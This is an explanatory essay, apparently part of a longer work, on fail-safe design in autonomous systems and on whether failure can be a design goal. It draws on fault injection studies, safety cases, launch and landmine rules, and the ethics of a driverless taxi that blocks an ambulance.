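A proof test may show that a backup works while everything around it is working normally. To learn what happens when something breaks, engineers use fault injection: they deliberately cause a fault and watch how the system responds. They intend the resulting failure so that they can learn from it before a fault occurs by accident.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, describes the common techniques for injecting faults. A "stuck-at" fault imitates permanent damage by holding a digital value at 0 or 1, while a bit flip imitates a temporary disturbance. Engineers can inject either into a simulated model early in development and later into a hardware prototype.

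Engineers can also use fault injection to estimate detection coverage, the share of faults that a system detects in time, but the estimate depends on which faults they inject. Suppose a computer detects 99.9% of bit flips but only 80% of loose connectors. If 95% of the injected faults are bit flips and the rest are loose connectors, the measured coverage is about 99%. If the faults on the road are split evenly between the two, the real coverage is about 90%, and the computer misses about nine times as many faults as its designers expect.

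### Searching for the worst moment

Most faults injected at random are harmless. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0, in simulated traffic. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no safety hazard. Fresh sensor data replaced wrong values several times a second, filters smoothed sudden changes, and on a clear road the car often had nothing to hit even after a wrong command.

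The researchers then looked for the moments when a single fault would be critical. They defined a car's safety margin, δ, as the distance it can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is above zero without the fault and at or below zero with it. In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s when another driver cuts in, and δ drops from 20 metres to 2. A fault at that moment raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and full braking can no longer prevent a collision.

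To find such cases, Jha and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each part of the driving system influences the others. They trained it on simulated trips with and without faults. The search had three steps:

1. Simulate a trip without faults and record the system's variables at every camera frame.
2. For each frame and each of 41 types of fault, use the network to predict how the car would move and what δ would become.
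3. Simulate only the faults that the network predicts will be critical.

A trip had 2,400 frames, which gave 98,400 possible faults, and simulating all of them would have taken 615 days. For three trips with Apollo, the search took less than four hours and flagged 561 critical faults. When the researchers simulated these, 460 led to a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. The critical faults clustered in 68 of the 7,200 frames, such as those where the software first registered a pedestrian or began to brake.

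The paper reports a speed-up of 3,690 times, but this counts only the search. The speed-up is still a few hundred times when the additional 54 hours spent simulating the flagged faults are included.

The comparison with random injection is less fair than it looks. The 460 hazardous faults are about 0.16% of all possible faults in the three trips, so 5,000 random picks from the same list should have included about eight. The random experiments found none, probably because many of them used milder faults. The random faults included 2,400 bit flips in the graphics processors that ran NVIDIA's software, while the targeted search corrupted the outputs of Baidu's software directly, often with extreme values.

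Even the targeted search tested how well the driving software tolerates faults, but did not test the backup. About 7% of the bit flips crashed or froze the software, which is when a car most needs its fail-safe. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle those cases.

More recent work injects faults at other levels of the car. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a test bench that connects real computing hardware to a simulated road. It delays sensor data, shifts a sensor's recorded position to imitate a misaligned camera, and flips bits in the processors while the simulated car is driving. A bench like this can expose timing problems that a simulation without real hardware might miss.

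*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) corrupts the commands that determine where a simulated car goes. A faulty command may skip a checkpoint, send the car through a restricted area or make a later part of the trip impossible. A monitor that checks only for collisions could accept all three kinds of command, because the car can obey them without hitting anything. The experiments also measure how often the monitor being tested rejects valid commands, which matters because a monitor could catch every bad command by rejecting every command it receives.

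These simulations include only the situations that somebody thought to build into them. If a simulator removes a pedestrian from the scene after a collision, no number of runs will reveal that a car might drag someone, as the Cruise car did.

### Proving that the switch works

Testing covers only the cases that engineers try, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case in a model. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of researchers and engineers, describes two main forms of formal verification. Model checking uses a computer to examine a model's possible states, and theorem proving derives a property from stated assumptions.

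The switch and the simple controller in a runtime assurance design suit these methods because engineers can keep both small. Suppose the main channel and the supervisor can each be working or faulty, the switch has two positions, and a counter records between zero and three missed messages. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations. A model checker can check all of them and confirm that, if the supervisor is working, the main channel never keeps control after three missed messages. It can't check every image a camera might produce.

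A proof about the simple controller might show that a car travelling at 30 m/s always stops before a stationary lorry if its backup takes over at least 90 metres away. That distance, from the earlier example, assumes a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the braking assumption is false and the car hits the lorry at about 62 km/h, even though the proof is still correct.

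Farrell and colleagues call this difference between models and the world the "reality gap". One of their cases is a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and choosing a good place to grip, then checked them with proofs and with monitors that ran alongside the robot. The monitors could detect faults the engineers injected. But in tests on physical equipment, the hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

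Perception is even harder to verify, because nobody can write an exact rule for what counts as a pedestrian. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a car that sees a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus and infers that somebody is crossing the road. A proof that the supervisor brakes for every pedestrian it detects doesn't show that it detects pedestrians correctly.

### What field records can add

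Field records show how a system handled real demands, but they are weak evidence about rare events. NATS's flight-plan processor handled more than 15 million plans before the one that stopped it in August 2023. By the rule above, 15 million successes support a claim of fewer than one failure in 5 million plans, which still allows an occasional shutdown. The record is even weaker evidence about the backup, which had to take over in very few of those cases.

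Cruise estimated that the flaw in its software could cause a collision with a similar risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise would have needed to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out even the higher rate with 95% confidence.

Field data are more useful for events that happen often, such as false trips. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during the San Francisco blackout. Even if every crossing went well, this would only support a claim that fewer than one crossing in about 2,300 goes badly under similar conditions. The crossings also weren't fully independent, because they all took place in one city on one day. Companies can learn more by recording the outcome every time a protection acted or should have acted, because a list of crashes leaves out successes and near misses.

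### IEEE 7009

In July 2024, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7009-2024, a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE (2024) describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms, written for developers, users and regulators. Its index terms include anomalous behaviour, responsible stakeholders and residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures. The standard is free to download.

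The project's 2017 authorisation, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), promised methods for testing how safely a system fails and for certifying the result on a scale "from weak to strong". The scope that IEEE published with the finished standard repeats most of the original wording but omits this promise. A single scale would have been hard to defend, because a system can handle one fault well and another badly. For example, a car might always survive a frozen planner but never detect a misaligned radar.

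The authorisation also mentioned criteria for safely ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations". Ending an operation suits a warehouse robot better than an aircraft, which has to keep flying after a fault. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), written while the standard was still being drafted, discusses one use case from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated sector. In November 2024, IEEE approved a follow-up project, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, on how to intervene when a system in use behaves anomalously.

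The working group also released a list of the literature it had gathered, the *7009X Evidence Base* (2024). Its chair, Wallace, explains the list in a short introduction with the same title as the standard, *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. Of the 505 sources listed, 70 (14%) are empirical studies and 365 are syntheses, which combine the results of other research. One good review can cover dozens of individual studies, so the low share of empirical studies isn't necessarily a weakness. But these counts don't show how many sources tested whether a fail-safe mechanism works.

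The 505 sources also include material for the follow-up project. The last version before that material was added, from June 2023, had 322 sources. Wallace warns that a source's presence on the list doesn't mean it influenced the standard. The list shows what the working group collected, so it can't establish that evidence supports any particular requirement.

### Safety cases

Somebody has to combine the tests, proofs and field data into a judgement about the whole system. In many industries, engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting.

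For the two-channel car, the main claim might be that it stops safely when its planner freezes, which depends on several smaller claims. Fault injection can provide evidence that the supervisor detects the freeze, model checking that the switch changes over, and proof tests that the brakes work. If the argument also depends on the hard shoulder being free, an assessor can ask what supports that assumption.

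*Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) distinguishes between claims about a product, claims about the process that produced it, and claims about how far to trust the argument itself. The process claim that a company followed IEEE 7009, for example, doesn't establish the product claim that its car won't leave its lane after a power failure.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, makes the safety case its central requirement. A developer must argue that its evidence is sufficient, submit the argument to independent assessment, and keep comparing its claims with experience in the field. The standard sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. This flexibility is useful for new technology, but it means that much depends on the assessor.

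British nuclear sites also use safety cases. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents one for a hypothetical robot that uses AI. Mulvana (2024) describes one for the initial design of an AI-assisted glovebox, a sealed container for handling nuclear material. These examples show how engineers can construct a safety case, but not yet whether it would predict how the machine behaves in use.

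Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a control problem, objected in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and may overlook evidence against it. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could be dangerous.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". He still recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and focusing them on risks.

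Defenders of safety cases have also proposed including objections in the argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that engineers list the reasons why a claim might be false and gain confidence only as they eliminate them. For example, engineers might claim that the supervisor detects a frozen planner because the planner's regular messages stop. This could be false if a separate program keeps sending the messages after the planner freezes, which engineers can test by freezing only the planner.

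This answers much of Leveson's objection, provided that somebody with no stake in the product also looks for reasons to doubt it, because a company's own engineers could list only the doubts they know how to dismiss. How well any of this works in practice is uncertain. Gleirscher and Kugele found a lack of research on whether reusable design patterns improve claims about a system's safety, and Farrell and colleagues say that combining different kinds of evidence into one defensible argument is an open problem.

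### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so such plans are optional. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but impose no duties, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it encounters certain anomalies or operates outside its intended limits.

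That description, like the 2017 authorisation for IEEE 7009, doesn't suit systems that have to keep running. High-risk systems under the Act include AI safety components used in running electricity supplies, where an interruption may itself be the hazard. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and most of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, don't apply to them directly. Article 15 doesn't specify how a developer should show that a fail-safe plan works, or how often it may fail.

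## Can failure itself be a design goal?

Engineers test a fail-safe by checking that the machine stops when it should. If it does, it has done what its designers intended, which is the opposite of what people usually mean by failing, so "deliberate failure" sounds like a contradiction.

The standard definition of failure, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is "the termination of the ability of an item to perform a required function". Del Frate (2012), in *Failure of Engineering Artifacts*, finds that this definition assumes, without saying so, that failure is unwanted and that engineers should avoid it whatever its consequences. If that is right, failure cannot sensibly be a design goal. Engineers often depart from the definition in other ways, for example by calling a worn part "failed" while it still works, but he thinks most of them would never challenge this assumption.

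Some materials scientists are an exception. *Failure* (Del Frate, 2014) explains that, for them, a fracture is simply what happens when the stress on a sample exceeds the load it can bear, and is no more negative than a fire is for a chemist. This neutral sense removes the contradiction, but also removes the idea that something has gone wrong, which is why most people care about failure.

The IEC's definition of a fault excludes an item's inability to work during maintenance or "other planned actions", so a lift that a technician has switched off isn't faulty. Stretching this exception to cover every intended shutdown, so that none counts as a fault, would hide the difference that matters to passengers. The technician chose the time and put up a notice, whereas a lift that detects a worn cable and stops between floors takes the people inside by surprise.

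### Functions, plans and reasons

Whether something has failed depends on its function, and philosophers of technology have studied how objects come to have functions. *Technological Understanding* (2025) distinguishes two sides of a function, people's intentions for an object and the physical structure that enables it to fulfil them. Following the philosopher Peter Kroes, it adds that both designers and users can determine the function. For example, a screwdriver that someone keeps for opening paint tins has a function its designers didn't give it.

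In their 2010 book *Technical Functions*, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas connect an object's function to a "use plan", the series of actions someone takes to reach a goal with it. The plan for a kettle is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. The philosopher Maarten Franssen analyses malfunction in terms of reasons. On his view, to call a kettle broken is to say that something about it gives people a reason not to boil water with it.

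Both accounts help explain deliberate failure. A kettle that switches itself off when empty stops heating, but the plan never included heating an empty kettle, and the cut-off gives nobody a reason to buy a different one. If the same switch opens in the same way when the kettle is full, the kettle has malfunctioned.

Stolte and colleagues cite the computer scientist John Knight, who pointed out that a fail-safe system that shuts down after an error still provides a benign service by falling silent and staying silent. Staying silent matters because a paper shredder that stops when it detects a hand, for example, must not restart a second later just because its sensor no longer detects the hand. Some of the automotive engineers in the same survey therefore require a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until someone takes a further step, such as resetting it from outside.

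### A blown fuse

The natural answer is that whether something has failed depends on which level of the system is being judged, and against what specification. A fuse is a thin piece of metal that carries a circuit's current and melts if the current is too high. Once melted, the fuse has failed at its everyday function of carrying current, but by melting it cut off the excess current and protected the circuit.

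Del Frate separates three notions of failure that engineers tend to mix: loss of function, departure from a specification, and damage to the material. He describes a steel trailer barrel for hauling chemicals whose inner surface had corroded badly but which had not leaked. One engineer treated it as a clear failure, while others thought it was still working properly, because they meant different things by "failure".

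The same distinctions apply to a blown fuse. Its metal has melted, so it is damaged. It can no longer carry current, but it has interrupted the current as intended. If it melted at the current its maker specified, it has also met its specification. Saying that the fuse both failed and worked is not a contradiction if it is clear which sense of failure is meant.

Specifications can't always settle whether a system has failed, however. Del Frate recounts how an electric wheelchair went out of control, drove off a subway platform and badly injured its user. Investigators found that radio waves at 1.89 GHz, a frequency that digital telephone networks use, had activated it. The manufacturer argued that the chair met its specification, which required protection only up to 1 GHz. The court rejected this defence because anyone who specifies a wheelchair for public places should allow for telephone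 networks. If meeting the specification were enough, a manufacturer could write one so narrow that no accident would count as a failure.

Del Frate avoids this in his own definition by measuring a product against its design team's goals. The wheelchair failed because its designers wanted people to be able to use it safely in public. But he accepts that, by this definition, a large and profitable sport utility vehicle is not a failure even if it is unusually dangerous to people in other cars, because protecting them was not one of its designers' goals.

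### The passenger who misses a flight

Answers based on levels and specifications also leave out the user. Suppose a driverless taxi on its way to an airport detects a fault in one of its steering computers. The faulty computer stops producing output and the taxi pulls over in a safe place, but the passenger misses a flight. For the passenger, the taxi has failed, even though it followed its specification.

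One definition in Del Frate's survey supports the passenger's view of failure. Ram Chillarege, writing about software, proposed that a product fails when it doesn't meet the customer's expectations or the customer can't do useful work with it. Another engineer, Ted Yellman, objected that a product that performs below its specification has failed even if its customers are content. Both have a point, since a passenger may be happy with a taxi whose backup brakes are dead, and a taxi may satisfy its engineers but never reach the airport.

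The two judgements are compatible, but people need to record both. If 50 out of 10,000 taxi trips end with a safe stop at the roadside, the company can truthfully claim that every faulty car stopped safely. It should also report that it left one passenger in 200 short of their destination. NATS made the first kind of statement when it said that its flight-plan processor had acted as programmed. The stranded passengers were also entitled to an account of how far the service had fallen short.

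### Three aims that people run together

"Designing for failure" can mean three quite different things.

Sometimes designers choose how a part will break if it breaks, but don't want it to break. Tempered glass is an example, since a pane that never breaks is a complete success. Manufacturers cool the glass rapidly, which leaves the surface in compression and the core in tension. According to Del Frate, this makes it about four times as strong as ordinary glass of the same thickness, and if it does break, it forms small, regular fragments that are less likely to cause serious injury. A pane with badly balanced stresses can shatter during manufacture, so designers have to follow rules such as making any hole at least as wide as the glass is thick.

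In other cases, designers make a machine stop when somebody or something detects danger, even though the machine could physically continue its task. An emergency stop button on a conveyor belt, for example, lets people shut off a working motor when someone's sleeve is caught in the belt.

Designers may also want a part to stop working by a set time or under a set stress, without waiting for anyone to detect danger. A fuse, for example, melts when too much current passes through it, with no sensor or decision involved. Similarly, a metal link holds some fire doors open until the heat of a fire melts the link and the doors swing shut.

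The difference affects what engineers have to prove. The maker of a window has to show that *if* it breaks, the pieces are small. The maker of an emergency stop has to show that it responds to danger, and the maker of a fuse has to show that it melts, because a fuse that survives every overload is useless.

### Destroying a rocket to protect the public

A rocket that leaves its planned course may head for a town even if its engines are working perfectly. Many rockets therefore carry a flight termination system, which shuts down the engines or uses explosives to break open the propellant tanks. The aim is to bring the rocket down before it reaches more people.

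The US launch rules in eCFR's *Safety criteria* limit the risk to the public to 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, and separately limit the risk to any individual to one in a million. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety stresses that expected casualties are an average, not a probability. At the limit, a million launches would cause 100 casualties on average, whether in 100 small accidents or one large one.

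Let *q* be the chance that a rocket leaves its course, *C* the average number of casualties if it then flies on, *D* the average number if the system destroys it, and *r* the chance that the system works when needed. Then:

expected casualties = *q*[(1 − *r*)*C* + *rD*]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *q* is 5%, *C* is 0.05 and *D* is 0.001.

| Chance that the termination system works | Expected casualties per launch | Within the limit of 0.0001? |
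|---|---|---|
| No system | 0.0025 | No |
| 95% | 0.00017 | No |
| 99% | 0.000075 | Yes |
| 99.9% | 0.000052 | Yes |

The rocket is too dangerous to launch without a system that can destroy it in flight. If that system works 99.9% of the time, about 95% of the remaining risk comes from debris that falls after it has destroyed the rocket, so a designed failure can work as intended and still hurt someone.

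The rules require more than the 99% reliability that would be enough here on average risk alone, because they also limit how bad a single accident may be. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average outside the areas the operator controls, an operator who relies on flight termination needs a system with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. This applies separately to the equipment on the rocket and any on the ground. If a successful abort needs both, and each only just meets the requirement, the combined reliability is about 0.998.

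Showing a reliability of 0.999 by trials alone would take roughly 3,000 rockets, which is impractical, so engineers have to build the case from analysis and tests of the parts.

The operator must also decide before launch which conditions will end the flight. The rules require the termination system to end it if the rocket crosses a safety limit. The system must also act if the tracking data become invalid and the rocket might go on to cross a limit, or if the rocket is approaching conditions that could disable the system and might then cross a limit. The system has to destroy the rocket while it still can, much as a car's monitor has to switch to the backup controller while that controller can still stop the car.

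### Starship's late break-up

SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, first flew at full size on 20 April 2023. It lost control over the Gulf of Mexico a few minutes after leaving Texas, and its automatic termination system issued the command to destroy it. SpaceX said all the detonators fired as expected. But the rocket stayed in one piece and kept tumbling for about 40 seconds, according to Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. Nobody was injured.

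In 40 seconds, a rocket travelling at, for example, 500 m/s covers 20 km. The US rules require operators to allow for the delay between the rocket crossing an abort limit and the moment when the termination system should activate. Starship's unexpected delay came after activation, between the explosions and the break-up.

Musk also said that the rocket's structure had proved stronger than expected. That strength, normally desirable in a rocket, hindered the designed failure. The detonators had worked, so testing them alone could not have revealed the problem. SpaceX improved the system and tested it again before the next flight that November.

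### Mines that have to stop working

The clearest requirement that a device stop working by a set date is in a treaty restricting landmines, Amended Protocol II, which countries adopted in 1996 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The requirement is in the protocol's technical annex and applies to anti-personnel mines that armed forces scatter from a distance, for example from aircraft or with artillery.

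At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it when an essential component, such as a battery, is permanently exhausted. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

| Time after an army lays 10,000 activated mines | Largest number that the annex allows |
|---|---|
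| 30 days | 1,000 that have not destroyed themselves |
| 120 days | 10 that still work as mines |

If *a* is the share of mines that don't destroy themselves and *b* is the share of those that the backup also fails to disable, the annex requires *ab* to be at most 0.001. When *a* is at its limit of 10%, *b* can be no more than 1%. A self-destruction mechanism that fails in only 1% of mines would allow a worse backup, with a *b* of up to 10%.

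A common-cause failure can disable both of a mine's mechanisms, just as it can disable both computers in a pair. If one manufacturing error does this in 2 mines out of 1,000, the design breaks the rule, however well the mechanisms work in the other mines. But sharing a part can also help. If the mine needs the same battery to self-destruct and to detonate when someone steps on it, a battery that dies early prevents the self-destruction but also disables the mine.

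Unlike the US launch rules, the annex states no confidence level for these limits.

A mine that no longer works still contains explosives, and people clearing the land can't safely assume that it won't explode. The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which most countries have joined, bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves.

### Weak links in nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons designers have used parts that fail under stress to make accidents less dangerous. A "strong link" keeps the energy needed for detonation away from the critical parts unless it receives the right signals. A severe fire might eventually destroy the strong link, so the weapon also contains "weak links", which it needs to detonate and which the fire should permanently disable first.

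The weak link must therefore fail before the strong link does, in slow fires as well as fast ones. The US safety criteria, which date from 1968, require the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident to be less than one in a million.

Weapon designers sum up the difficulty as "always/never", meaning that the weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it to and never otherwise. A weak link that fails too easily makes the weapon unreliable, while one that is too strong may leave it able to detonate after the barrier has failed.

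### How a designed failure can itself fail

A designed failure can go wrong by not happening when it is needed, or by happening when it isn't, which is a false trip or close to one.

| Designed failure | If it doesn't happen when needed | If it happens when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| A fuse melts | The cable overheats and may start a fire | The lights go out for no good reason |
| A termination system destroys a rocket | The rocket flies on towards people | The operator loses a healthy rocket |
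| A mine destroys itself | The mine can still kill someone months later | The army loses a defence it was relying on |
| A weak link gives way | An accident is more likely to cause a detonation | The weapon doesn't work when ordered |

Starship shows that a failure can also happen too late, which may be as bad as its not happening at all.

The two errors often harm different people, so the rules may control only one of them. The mine treaty limits how many mines survive too long but not how many destroy themselves too early, which is a problem for the army. In the rocket example, wrongly destroying one healthy rocket in 1,000 would add only about 0.000001 expected casualties, but the operator would lose a rocket and its cargo.

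For parts that respond to stress, the two errors also limit how much a designer can gain by making the part stronger or weaker. Suppose a circuit normally carries up to 10 amps and its cable overheats at 20. The manufacturer aims for fuses that melt at 15 amps, but individual fuses vary around that value in a bell curve. These numbers are invented, and real fuses also respond to how long the current lasts.

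| Standard deviation of the melting current | Fuses that melt at 10 amps or less | Fuses that survive 20 amps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 amp | About 3 in 10 million | About 3 in 10 million |
| 2 amps | About 6 in 1,000 | About 6 in 1,000 |

Doubling the variation makes both errors about 20,000 times as common. A part that has to fail at the right time can be harder to make well than one that only has to hold. A cable can be made thicker to compensate for uneven quality. Making a fuse stronger reduces needless melting, but it also makes the fuse survive dangerous currents more often. The remedies are to make the fuses more alike or to widen the gap between the normal and the dangerous current, for example with a thicker cable.

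### Is safety the real goal?

Many engineers would object that they want a fuse to prevent a fire, and that melting is only the means. If someone invented a cable that couldn't overheat, they would leave the fuse out. Circuit breakers have already replaced fuses in many homes, because they also cut off the current but residents can switch them back on. If failure were the goal, engineers would have no reason to prefer a device that survives.

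The objection is right that failure is never a final goal, but the same is true of almost everything engineers design. Nobody wants a short stopping distance for its own sake, yet it is a design goal because engineers set a figure for it, test whether the car meets it and reject the design if it doesn't. They treat the loss of a mine's function in the same way, so failure can also be a design goal in the ordinary sense of a requirement.

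Engineers who see failure as a means rather than a goal will keep looking for a less disruptive way to fail. For NATS, that meant setting aside one flight plan instead of disconnecting the whole processor. If disconnection had been the goal, the events of 28 August 2023 would have counted as a success and given engineers no reason to change the system.

If failure is a means, designers must also decide when a machine should not fail. US launch rules require operators to design their abort limits to avoid destroying a rocket when this would put the public at more risk than letting it fly on. The duty to protect against a major accident by aborting can also end late in a flight, if the rocket can still complete a useful mission and ending the flight would not materially reduce the danger.

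The mine treaty requires mines to stop working within 120 days, even if the army that laid them still wants them and believes that no civilian is near. This strict rule makes sense because a buried mine can't tell a soldier from a farmer, and the army has an interest in deciding that its minefield is still needed. A conditional rule makes more sense for a rocket, because its operator has tracking data and has worked out the abort rules in advance. The case for scheduling the failure in advance gets stronger the less anyone can rely on good judgement at the time.

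## Who may be made to bear the harm of a designed failure?

Suppose a driverless taxi stops in front of an ambulance on a narrow street. The patient waiting for the ambulance loses the same number of minutes whether the taxi's motor burned out or its software detected a steering fault and stopped the car, as its designers had decided a year earlier that it should.

Designers choose in advance that a self-driving taxi will stop when it detects certain problems, whereas nobody chooses for its motor to burn out, even if somebody was careless in making it. A company with thousands of these taxis in one city can also predict that some of them will eventually get in an ambulance's way. During the San Francisco blackout, an ambulance that met a disabled Waymo car arrived 40 minutes late. A maker can answer for a fault by showing that it took enough care, but for a response it chose in advance, it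 also has to explain why the harm should fall on these people and not on others.

Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, add that programming moves a decision from the driver to engineers. People rarely blame a driver for choosing badly in a collision, unless the driver was negligent, because the driver has only a second to react. Engineers have months to think, so the public may hold them to a higher standard.

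### Fewer deaths, but different victims

The simplest argument for a designed failure is that it lowers the total harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city's driverless taxis develop 10,000 steering faults a year. If the cars stop in their lane, they block an ambulance 20 times a year, and two of those delays kill the patient.

| Response to the fault | Passengers killed | Other road users killed | Patients killed by delay | Total per year |
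|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop in the lane | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Creep to the kerb, then stop | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

Stopping in the lane causes seven fewer deaths a year than driving on. Rejecting it to spare the two patients would mean accepting the deaths of nine other people. But creeping to the kerb is better than either option. The result also depends on the share of delays that are fatal, which nobody knows well. If it were half instead of a tenth, stopping in the lane would kill 11 people a year, one more than driving on.

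The totals also don't show that risk is transferred from passengers and pedestrians to patients. Menon and Alexander argue that such a transfer needs explicit justification even if the overall risk falls. They give the example of an automated car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid hitting someone. Compulsory vaccination is a real example. It saves many lives by protecting the whole population but harms a few vulnerable people.

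British safety law generally requires companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, a company may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If a software change would let the taxis reach the kerb, the company would struggle to defend leaving them in the lane.

ALARP provides much less guidance on who should bear the remaining risk. Several designs may meet it but distribute that risk differently, and Menon and Alexander find that most guidance outside the nuclear industry gives little help in choosing between them. They also note that a system may not have the lowest possible risk even if every subsystem meets ALARP separately. A taxi company could minimise its own cars' collisions by stopping them instantly, but leave the ambulance service worse off. If the cars crept to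 the kerb instead, people in the street would face slightly more danger and patients much less. However, a company can't use cheaper rides to justify extra risk under ALARP, because only safety benefits count.

Menon and Alexander describe several "risk profiles" to make the choice explicit. Under "fairness in improvement", designers try to reduce every risk by a similar amount. The lane stop fails this test because it raises the risk to patients. Under "fairness in outcome", designers try to bring all risks to a similar level by reducing the greatest first. After the lane stop, the greatest is the risk to patients, which is four times as high as either of the others. Designers using another profile accept more risk now in return for fewer deaths later, but Menon and Alexander would use it only to adjust the other profiles, and only with an explicit justification. That caution seems right,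 since a patient who dies this year does not benefit from a safer fleet in ten years.

The zero in the table is also disputable, because cars with human drivers break down and block ambulances too. If the taxis replace such cars, patients already bore some of this risk, and the taxis shift less of it onto them than the table suggests.

### Is a programmed stop an act or an omission?

Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull them out. If a programmed stop allows harm, its designers may need less justification than if it does harm.

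The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in 1993 that whether removing someone's protection counts as killing or as letting die depends partly on who provided it. On a view like his, a taxi that stops and blocks an ambulance can allow harm to its passenger while doing harm to the patient. The company was giving the passenger a ride, so stopping withdraws the company's own help and resembles an omission. But somebody else is bringing help to the patient, so blocking the ambulance is closer to locking out a rescuer than to declining to join the rescue.

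The company could reply that driving on is programmed too. Engineers who left out the stopping rule would in effect have decided that faulty cars keep going, and would have to answer for the pedestrians those cars hit. This is a good reply, because once a company puts the cars on the road, its designers have to choose what a faulty car does. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore can't by itself rule out the stop. It still affects how strong a reason the designers need to program the stop, but saving several lives for each one lost is a strong reason.

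The distinction matters more after the car has stopped. Leaving it there for 40 minutes is an omission, but the company responsible for that omission also created the obstruction. A builder who drops bricks on a road has to clear them up, even if dropping them was the only way to avoid hitting somebody.

### Means and side effects

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, separates harm people intend from harm they only foresee. Under the usual version, an act with a harmful effect can be permissible if the act isn't wrong in itself, the person doesn't intend the harm as a goal or a means, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

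A rough test of whether a harm is a side effect or a means is to imagine that it doesn't happen and see whether the plan still works. If the ambulance finds another street, the taxi's stop protects people just as well, so the delay is a side effect. By contrast, a car that steers into a heavy vehicle to soften its own crash needs that vehicle to absorb the impact, so it uses the other driver's exposure to harm as a means.

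Calling a harm a side effect can make it too easy to accept. The political philosopher Michael Walzer made this point in 1977 about soldiers who foresee civilian deaths. He added the condition that they must also try to reduce those deaths and accept some sacrifice to do so. A taxi company that met his condition would pay for more remote assistants, tow trucks and software that avoids narrow streets, even in a year when no patient died.

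The philosopher T. M. Scanlon denies that intentions decide whether an act is permissible. A patient waits just as long whatever the designers intended, and two engineers could write the same stopping rule with different motives. His objection is hard to answer for a single rule. Intentions are more useful for predicting what a company will do next. A company has a reason to remove a delay it sees as a side effect and to keep one it profits from.

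### People who gain nothing from the machine

The passenger chose to ride in the taxi and gets some benefit from it, but the patient may never have used one. Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For instance, we put one another at risk by driving past each other's houses, but on the whole each of us gains from an arrangement that lets everybody do so.

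By this standard the lane stop does quite well for the average resident who never takes a taxi. In the table, it saves 5.5 road users a year compared with driving on but leads to the deaths of two patients, so it reduces the average resident's risk by 3.5 in a million. But a housebound person who needs ambulances five times as often as other people faces an extra risk of about 10 in a million, and gains nothing from safer streets because she is never on them. If the cars creep to the kerb instead, her extra risk falls to about 1 in a million.

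No rule benefits everybody, and a city that waited for one that did would have no buses, building sites or ambulances. This is a reason to judge the whole system of risks instead of each machine. The housebound person may lose from the taxis but gain from the taxes the taxi owners pay. A company that relies on such offsets should be able to identify them, because they are easy to claim. Fairness doesn't rule out the stop, but it is a further reason to prefer the kerb, and it gives the housebound person a stronger claim to compensation than the passenger has.

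### Choosing whom a crash endangers

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Much of the writing on automated cars is about this kind of choice, and philosophers and journalists have asked what a driverless car should do if it faces one.

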